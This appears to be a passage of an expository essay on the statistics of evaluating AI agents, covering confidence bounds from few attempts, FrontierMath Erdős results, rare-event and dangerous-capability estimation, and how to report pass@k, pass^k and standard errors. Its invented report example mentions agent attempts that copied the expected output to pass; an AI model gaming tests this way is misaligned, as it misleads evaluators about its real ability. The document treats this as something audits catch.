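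These results come from tasks that a program can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier. He also argues that, on OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His comparison uses 80% success, so if he is right, the choice of tasks is a bigger problem for forecasts than the choice of success rate.

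## What one attempt can show

METR makes several attempts at every task in its suite and still can't measure the longest time horizons precisely. Most opinions about models rest on much less evidence, often one conversation or one published example. One valid success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it does the task reliably takes many attempts. A single failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because the next attempt might succeed.

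A success is valid only if the result is correct, the attempt followed the rules, and neither guessing nor human help explains it. One right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence of ability because the model could have guessed it, but a correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence, even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. A model can therefore be able to do a task that it usually fails.

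### Bounds from a few attempts

Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1−p)^n, to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound after n failures and no successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the success rate were any higher, that many failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After n successes and no failures, the matching lower bound is 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts | Upper bound if all fail | Lower bound if all succeed |
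|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

One failure rules out almost nothing, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one attempt in 20. Ten failures in ten attempts, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's cyber range, are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. When all n attempts fail and n is large, this upper bound is close to 3/n. One success proves that the rate is above zero but is very weak evidence of reliability. To show with the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row.

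These bounds are limits on the success rate rather than best guesses of it. Someone who initially considers every success rate equally likely would expect a rate of 50%. One failure would lower that estimate to 33%, and ten would lower it to 8%. One failure is therefore evidence against a model, but far too weak to establish that it can't do the task.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and use the same settings. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that a critic can choose a question on which the model's most likely answer is wrong and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 will then give the wrong answer every time, so twenty failures may tell the critic little more than one. Sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them might still find the right one almost every time.

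### Selected demonstrations and first impressions

Published examples tend to make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented samples of text from its new model, GPT-2, and reported that it took "a few tries to get a good sample". About half of the model's samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on technical ones. A footnote said that OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand but believed they were "not too unrepresentative".

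OpenAI said the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, took ten tries. If half of all tries had been good enough and OpenAI had stopped at the first good one, it would have needed ten or more tries only about 0.2% of the time. So either good samples were much rarer on that prompt, or OpenAI wanted something better than a reasonable sample. If it kept the best of ten, the story was probably better than about 93% of single attempts.

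A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't estimate the success rate. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds will always have a success to publish, whether the rate is 90% or 0.1%, so the lower bound of 5% for one success in one attempt no longer applies. If the publisher reveals that the one success took 100 attempts, the reader can calculate one-sided bounds of 0.05% and 4.7%.

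Someone who tries a model once can make the opposite mistake. Suppose 1,000 people each give the same task to a model that solves it 30% of the time. About 700 of them will see it fail, and many may conclude that it can't do the task. From the same group, an enthusiast could collect about 300 genuine successes and a critic about 700 genuine failures. The same commenter on GPT-3 thought that critics shared bad samples even more eagerly than others shared good ones.

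A popular argument in 2020 was that sampling from GPT-3 could prove that the model knew something but never that it didn't. A failure might come from bad luck, a confusing prompt or poor settings, so the question was whether any prompt would work. The argument is logically correct, but if it is taken too far, no negative result would ever count against a model, because there is always another prompt to try. A claim that a model can't do a task is easier to test if it includes the conditions, for example that fewer than 3% of attempts succeed with a given prompt, harness and budget.

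Frequent use doesn't necessarily correct these impressions. As models improve, people who work with them every day come to expect good results, so the remaining mistakes stand out more. They may then underestimate both how much the models have improved and how much more they could improve. This is plausible but rests on personal experience. A user could test it by recording every attempt and comparing the success rate with their impression.

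Regular users also notice that a model can do one task very well and then fail at a nearly identical one. This could be luck, or one of the tasks could be consistently harder for the model for reasons people don't see. Repeating both tasks several times would distinguish between these explanations.

### Luck, poor prompts and small budgets

When a user rewrites a prompt after a failure and the next attempt succeeds, the new wording may not be the reason. If the model solves the task 30% of the time whatever the wording, a user who rewrites the prompt after every failure will still succeed within five attempts 83% of the time.

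An early dispute about GPT-3 shows why these causes are hard to separate. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but they used it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that changed the prompts and the sampling. Douglas Summers-Stay later gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, and it solved half of them. The game may well have made the model worse, but a model will get some failed questions right on a second attempt even if nothing changes, so the retest alone can't show how much removing the game helped.

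A fair test requires repeated attempts under both conditions. If an old prompt succeeds in none of ten attempts and a new one succeeds in six of ten, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

Repeating an attempt is useless if the token budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, as it can be on AISI's cyber range. It helps to record whether each failed attempt reached a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models these as separate outcomes, using ten samples per question and budgets from 128 to 4,096 tokens. A larger budget is the obvious next step if most failed attempts ran out of tokens, but it is less likely to help if most reached a wrong answer.

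### FrontierMath Erdős

By the middle of 2026, AI systems had solved several open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls these results an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to research. They don't show how often it does. OpenAI announced results on ten problems in August, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company acknowledged failures on other major problems without disclosing how many. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator". Ten successes out of 12 problems would be a far higher success rate than ten out of 1,000.

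Their benchmark fixes the set of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and the proof has to pass a strict checker, so a lucky guess at the answer earns no credit. Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

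Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
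| 126: prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside larger graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt, and only this result can be compared with the other models' zeros. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total computing cost at more than $220,000. The three extra solutions therefore cost more than $60,000 each. A proof is just as useful to mathematicians whether it took one attempt or 50, but anyone who wants to predict the next result needs to know the number of attempts and their cost.

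Larger budgets probably explain most of the rise from two to five. All ten solutions to conjectures 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four solutions to the others cost more. Repeating the benchmark with a $300 limit would therefore probably give a score of two again.

An accounting problem in the main run supports the same conclusion. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the harness used the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in this run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score. The same 68 attempts gave two solutions within $300 and three within about $550. The correction is imperfect because the agent saw the wrong remaining budget and might have worked differently with the right one.

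The repeated attempts also strengthen the comparison between models. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs, which is good evidence of a real difference on these two conjectures. Scores of two and zero alone would be weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the others, because if two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, the same model would solve both about half the time. On a first inspection, Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, so its success did not depend on finding one particular idea.

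The failures are harder to interpret. Astra made between two and five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, 172 in total, and solved none of them. Three failures at one conjecture are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%. Few of the 56 can have rates that high, because if ten of them had a 50% rate, three attempts at each would have solved about nine. But rates around 1% are still possible. If all 56 had a 1% chance per attempt, all 172 attempts would fail about 18% of the time.

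Some failures may reflect the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on unit distances, with an 18-page proof. A later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An agent could therefore find the right argument but run out of money before completing a formal proof.

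Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. OpenAI supplied many of these solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. Some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve were therefore solved within two months. The total of 17 combines different budgets and numbers of attempts, and includes any solutions that people found without AI, so it isn't a score for any model.

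### Success rates too small to observe directly

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know whether a success rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, for example when the task is dangerous and many people could attempt it. With direct testing, it takes about 3,000 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 0.1%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 attempts, because the relative standard error is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of attempts and p is the success rate.

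If the task belongs to a benchmark, results on the other tasks can help. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them by fitting a Beta distribution, much as Tironi and colleagues do. It reports predictions at least as good as those of other methods for every model and sampling budget tested.

Suppose this fit gives Beta(0.5, 9.5), with an average success rate of 5%. After 20 failures, a task has an expected success rate of 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5 + 20), or 1.7%, and a 52% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where there is the least data. The 20 failures also don't rule out that the task is impossible.

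#### Milestones

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) proposed ways to estimate a low success rate on a single task. One divides the task into milestones that an agent has to reach in order. The evaluator tests each milestone separately, starting the agent as if it had reached the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates.

If a task has two stages and the agent passes each 5% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.25%. In a hundred full attempts, only about five would reach the second stage, and there is a 78% chance that all hundred would fail. Testing each stage separately 100 times would give about five successes at each. This takes roughly the same amount of computing, and the estimate of the overall success rate has about a tenth of the variance it would have from full attempts.

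The method can give badly wrong estimates if a model can reach the goal without passing every milestone in order. Researchers later tested it on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. The estimates were generally good when a full attempt counted only if it passed every milestone in order. When any correct final result counted, the measured success rate fell outside the method's confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were usually too low, which is a more serious error than overestimating when the task is dangerous.

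The estimate also depends on the work each stage starts from. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven left poor work for the next stage. Starting the second stage from this work gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but with only one success in 100 attempts, it is statistically compatible with either estimate.

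#### Help from an expert

When an agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model generates several possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least likely. An expert chooses the first action that makes progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more bits of information the choice supplies. If the choices supply b bits in total, the estimated success rate is 2^(−b).

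The main flaw in this method, called expert best-of-N, is that even choosing the first action adds at least one bit to the total. A task with 20 trivial steps would therefore total at least 20 bits, which gives an estimated success rate of about one in a million, although the agent might complete it nearly every time. No formula can convert the total into a reliable success rate, because an easy task with many steps can have the same total as a hard task with few.

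The researchers who tested the milestone method proposed an alternative, the expert completion ratio. The expert counts what share of the generated actions would make progress at each step, and the evaluator multiplies these shares. The table shows results for three of the ten tasks:

| | Agent script | Debugging a program | Marathon pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in full attempts, all milestones required | 1% | 30% | 20% |
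| Success rate in full attempts, final result only | 3% | 40% | 25% |
| Milestone estimate | 0.1% | 36% | 18% |
| Expert best-of-N estimate | 0.8% | 5% | 0.0% |
| Expert completion ratio estimate | 0.8% | 30% | 8% |

Expert best-of-N was close on the hardest of these tasks but far too low on the other two. The expert completion ratio did better, although its estimate was still less than half the measured rate on the marathon task. It also relies on an expert to recognise which actions make progress, and this may be difficult on tasks that no agent has solved. The researchers concluded that only full attempts were reliable enough for critical decisions.

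#### Newer estimators for rare outputs

Other methods are meant to estimate much smaller probabilities from a model's internal calculations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared four of them on the narrow problem of estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through small models.

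Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for oversampling them. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no such input, so the estimate was zero. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's activations (its internal numerical values) for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This avoids zero estimates, but it treats the parts as independent when they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events most.

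Parulekar and Liu's method resembles the use of milestones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each threshold gives the token's probability. If half pass each time, 20 thresholds reach a probability of about one in a million. The method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token.

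Across the estimators, the standard deviation of those errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. The reference values were also uncertain, because even 4.3 billion inputs produce a token with a probability of one in a billion only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

The best method depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Parulekar and Liu's method did better overall when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety test.

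These results are a long way from estimating an agent's chance of completing a difficult task. The models had only one to four layers, each event was a single token, and the randomness came from the input, not from repeated attempts. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to this problem. Angell and colleagues fix the request and estimate how often a model would give a harmful response. They sample from a version of the model altered to give such responses more often, then correct for the alteration. This needs far fewer samples than direct testing, but a complete response to one request is much simpler than an attempt with hundreds of steps.

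## How to report a distribution of attempts

The same attempts can support very different scores, so the right one to report depends on what the reader plans to do with the agent. With 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 98.4% by coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) but 41.4% with the best rule for selecting an answer.

### Which statistic fits which decision

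| Decision | Statistic | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Use the agent once and accept the result | pass@1, or the median for a score on a scale | Flight task: median AUC of 0.7412 |
| Rely on the agent for a repeated duty | pass^k, or a low percentile such as the 5th | GPT-4o on retail tasks: pass@1 of about 61%, pass^8 of about 25% |
| Make several attempts and keep the best | best-of-k, with the selection rule the user will really have | Flight task: median of 0.7493 for the best of three, chosen by evaluation score |
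| Judge what a persistent attacker could do | pass@k, or a high percentile | The Last Ones: 3 completions in 10 attempts, which implies a 66% chance of at least one in three |

The choice of k should depend on the decision the evaluation informs. An agent that files a daily report correctly 98% of the time has only a 55% chance of going 30 days without a mistake, so someone who needs a month without mistakes should look at pass^30. For an attacker, k is the number of attempts they can make before someone stops them. When results add up over many uses, as hours saved do, the mean is more useful than the median.

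An average can rank two models in the wrong order for a user who can check results and retry. Wang gives the example of a model that solves each question in 10% of attempts and another that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model's average is five times as high, but with enough attempts the first would solve every question.

### Two sources of error in an average

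Suppose an evaluator makes K attempts at each of n tasks and averages the results. The squared standard error of that average is

SE² = [Var(p) + E(p(1−p))/K] / n,

where Var(p) is the variance of the success rate between tasks and E(p(1−p)) is the average variance within a task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this by treating the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

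With n = 500 tasks and E(p(1−p)) = 0.10, the noise from attempts is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points, for one attempt per task. Ten attempts per task reduce it to 0.45 points. If the agent's average is 60%, the total variance is 0.24 and Var(p) is 0.14, so the choice of tasks contributes 1.7 points. Ten attempts per task therefore reduce the full standard error only from 2.2 points to 1.7, although they measure the agent's performance on these 500 tasks more precisely.

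An evaluator who treated all 5,000 attempts as independent would get a standard error of 0.7 points, which is much too small. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Related tasks cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error. The same adjustment may matter on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 projects.

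Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a set of true-or-false questions has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature zero the model would answer each question either always correctly or always wrongly. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one attempt per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at the normal temperature repeated attempts can reduce it. Some users can no longer choose the temperature. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature setting.

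#### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, most of Var(p) cancels in the difference between their scores, because tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. The evaluator subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. The table continues the example above, with two such agents whose success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks.

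| Standard error of the difference | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent attempts a different 500 tasks | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Both attempt the same 500 tasks | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Same tasks, with conclusions only about those tasks | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

Pairing and repetition work best together. Once pairing has removed much of the variation between tasks, most of the remaining noise comes from variation between attempts. Wang found, across many models and benchmarks, that attempts usually contributed more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of tasks did, and about twice as much on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% need to differ by about 12 points for a significant result without pairing or repetition. Using either method reduces this to about 8 points, and using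 both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Estimating the two terms from a few attempts requires a correction. Tasks with the same success rate will have different observed rates by chance, so the observed variance between tasks is too large. If c of K attempts succeed at a task with success rate p, c(K−c)/(K(K−1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1−p). The evaluator averages this estimate over the tasks, divides by K and subtracts the result from the observed variance between tasks. In Wang's test on pairs of models with five attempts per question, leaving out the correction gave errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

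### How many attempts a comparison needs

A simple rule gives the number of attempts or runs needed for each agent:

16 × sd² / gap²,

where gap is the smallest difference worth detecting and sd is the standard deviation of whatever the evaluator repeats. It follows from the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues. The difference between two averages of m runs has a standard deviation of sd × √(2/m). To detect the gap 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of these standard deviations. Solving for m gives 2 × 2.8² × sd²/gap², and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

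The rule also gives nine runs per agent for a typical 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting that gap 95% of the time would take 15 runs per agent. For single attempts at the flight task, with a standard deviation of 0.0107 and a gap of 0.0053, the rule gives 65 attempts per agent, close to the 66 that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated. For a single pass-or-fail task with success rate p, sd² is about p(1−p), so distinguishing success rates of 50% and 60% takes about 400 attempts per agent.

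The rule treats the tasks as fixed. Miller gives a fuller formula for the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect when the conclusion has to extend to similar tasks:

2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n].

Here ω² is the variance between tasks of the difference in success rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average variances within tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The example's assumptions, which include a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates, make ω² equal to 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. With 1/12, the smallest detectable difference falls from 12.9 points to 6.8, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller reports.

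Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a lead that disappeared when she repeated the test. One configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher than another across five tasks, entirely because it was ahead by 0.300 on one of them. After three more runs of each configuration, the gap was 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the two scored the same on that task.

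Small studies also exaggerate the gains they do detect. Suppose a new agent is really 1 point better than the old one, and a researcher runs each agent once. If each agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the observed difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 4.2 points. Any significant gain would therefore be more than four times the real one.

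Evaluators should choose the gap before they see the results. Jarmak suggests using the smallest improvement that would change the decision, and cites advice to estimate the standard deviation from at least 20 pilot runs. Many comparisons need fewer runs than that in total, so a standard deviation from similar earlier tests may be the only practical starting point. Jarmak also warns about the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. In one reinforcement-learning study, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, when there were fewer than ten runs.

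### Percentiles and maximums

Estimating the extremes of a distribution reliably takes many more attempts than estimating its average. Ten attempts have only a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of including at least one from the top 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts, or 299 if the target is the top 1%.

An evaluator can put a confidence interval on a percentile without assuming a shape for the distribution. Each independent attempt has a 50% chance of scoring below the true median, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. In the invented accuracies from the first section (52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 67, 72 and 85), the sample median is 62. The true median lies outside the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest only if at most one attempt, or at least nine, scored below it. This happens about 2% of the time, so 55 to 72 is a 98% confidence interval for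 the true median.

The same method shows that ten attempts reveal little about the top of the distribution. The highest of ten scores is above the true 90th percentile only 65% of the time, so the data give no upper limit for that percentile at the usual 95% confidence. With 100 attempts, the range from the tenth-highest score to the highest is a 97% confidence interval for the 95th percentile, but its upper end is still the best attempt. Evaluators should calculate percentiles separately for each task, because a high score in pooled data may reflect an easy task rather than a good attempt.

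A best score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because reporting only the best score favors whoever made more attempts. Even when the number of attempts is equal, best scores can hide large differences between models. On the expense task in *SaaS-Bench*, an Opus model and a Qwen model each had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but the Qwen model reached that score only once.

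### A minimum report

The table shows a complete report for an invented agent that made ten attempts at each of ten pass-or-fail tasks.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Agent and harness | model and harness versions, default temperature |
| Budget per attempt | $5, which two attempts reached |
| Attempts | 10 tasks, 10 attempts at each |
| Successes on each task | 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 |
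| pass@1 | 59% (standard error 3.1 points on these tasks, 13.0 for similar tasks) |
| pass@5 | 77.5% |
| pass^5 | 37.5% |
| Best of five | 68%, chosen by tests that the agent wrote |
| Cost of an attempt | 5th percentile $0.35, median $0.90, 95th percentile $3.10 |
| Exclusions | three attempts that a server failure ended, all replaced |
| Compliance audit | a reviewer read all 62 passing attempts; three had copied the expected output and count as failures |
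| Cost per success | $118 for 59 successes, or $2.00 |

The success counts are the most useful line. A reader can use them to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to ten, see how much of the variation is within tasks and make a paired comparison with another agent. For example, the task with nine successes has a pass^5 of C(9, 5)/C(10, 5), or 50%, which is averaged with the values for the other tasks.

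The counts also give both standard errors. For these ten tasks, the average of c(10−c)/90 is 0.099, so the standard error is √(0.099/100), or 3.1 points. For similar tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the ten observed success rates, 0.41, divided by √10, or 13.0 points. Ten attempts per task therefore measure the agent fairly well on these tasks but give very little information about how it would do on others.

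Suppose all three rule-breaking attempts were on the ninth task, which no honest attempt solved. Counting them as successes would raise pass@1 by 3 points, to 62%, but pass@5 by 9 points, to 87%. The audit therefore matters most for statistics used to judge risk, such as pass@5. The evaluator should also decide before testing which failures justify a replacement attempt. A server fault justifies one, but a crash caused by the agent using too much memory is an ordinary failure.

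According to a checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state what variation an error bar covers and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. With ten runs, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error. Under the same checklist, authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For nine successes in ten attempts, the usual formula gives an interval of 71% to 109%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 55% to 99.7%.

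### What system cards and leaderboards disclose

Papers rarely say how many runs a score is based on, as Bjarnason and colleagues noted in early 2026. Some developers now disclose more. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores averaged over five trials, with maximum reasoning effort, default sampling and up to a million tokens of context. The model averaged 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. At that score, averaging five runs leaves at most 0.5 points of noise from variation between attempts, even if every failure was due to chance. The results table has no standard deviations, though, so a reader can't tell whether the same tasks failed each time.

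Small details of the set-up can affect scores more than noise does. R&D World (2026) compares two Anthropic models with the same weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which scored 88.0% and 84.3% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores differed because Fable 5 switches to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier intervenes. Token budgets also need careful description. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication, changing "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". AISI's experiments with larger budgets showed that such a change can determine whether an agent finishes a long task.

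Benchmark papers have begun to report consistency as well. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, gives the average pass rate, pass@3 and pass^3 for three runs of one agent. But one of the three was chosen because it was the complete run closest to the results in the paper's main table, which can make the results look more repeatable than they are.

The leading models on leaderboards often have close scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Whether a one-point lead is meaningful depends on the spread between runs. If each model's index had a standard deviation of 1 point and two equally good models were each run once, the first would lead the second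 by at least a point 24% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65, a lead that noise of that size could not easily explain.

### Cost, comparability and clutter

The main objection to repeated attempts is their cost. Someone who wants a precise average may do better to spend the money on more tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first.

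The formula for the standard error leads to the same advice. With the variances from the 500-task example, 1,500 attempts give a standard error of 1.3 points if each is at a different task, and 1.9 points if they are split among 500 tasks, with three attempts at each. However, most agent benchmarks have a fixed set of tasks, and good new ones are expensive to write. One attempt per task also can't show whether the agent is consistent, however many tasks there are.

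#### More attempts at borderline tasks

Evaluators can get the same precision from fewer attempts by concentrating them on tasks where the result is uncertain. For a fixed total, the average is most precise when each task's number of attempts is proportional to √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation of a single attempt at a task with success rate p. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. If half of the tasks have a 50% success rate and half have a 99% rate, the first group should get about five times as many attempts per task. This would cut the noise variance by 31% compared with dividing the same total equally among tasks.

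The evaluator doesn't know the success rates in advance, so *Position* (2025) proposes making a few attempts at every task, estimating the standard deviations and dividing the remaining attempts accordingly. This can bias the estimates. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task, adds eight more only if the first two disagree, and then pools the results. For a task with a 10% success rate, the first two attempts both fail 81% of the time, and the evaluator records zero. The average estimate is about 4% instead of 10%.

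The method in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias. It gives every task at least one new attempt in the second stage, averages each stage separately and combines the two averages using weights chosen before the test. It also uses the results on all tasks to estimate each task's variance, so it does not assume zero variance for a task the model has failed on every attempt so far.

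They tested the method on 8.7 million recorded answers from six Qwen models, covering 107 combinations of model and benchmark. For the same number of attempts, it reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% at eight attempts per task and 33.6% at 64. Achieving the same reductions without the method would take about one extra attempt per task at eight attempts and about 32 extra at 64. The variance rose in only one combination, by at most 2.4%.

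Adaptive allocation is a poor choice for measuring risk because it gives few attempts to tasks that nearly always fail, where a rare success would matter most. It can also leave some tasks with fewer than k attempts, which is too few for the standard estimators of pass@k and pass^k.

#### Keeping scores comparable and readable

Scores from repeated attempts can still be compared with older scores. An average over ten attempts per task estimates the same pass@1 as a single attempt, only more precisely. Pass@k, pass^k and best-of-k depend on k, but readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k at whatever k another study used if the evaluator publishes the success counts. Changes in harness or budget are a bigger obstacle to comparison, and no choice of statistic corrects for them.

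The full report does not have to appear beside every score. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each average and stating the number of questions. For the invented agent, a leaderboard could show "59% (3.1), 10 tasks × 10 attempts", with a note that the standard error applies to those tasks and a link to the rest of the report. Wang recommends that leaderboard maintainers publish results for each question, ideally with several attempts at each, and measure the noise once for everyone who uses the benchmark.
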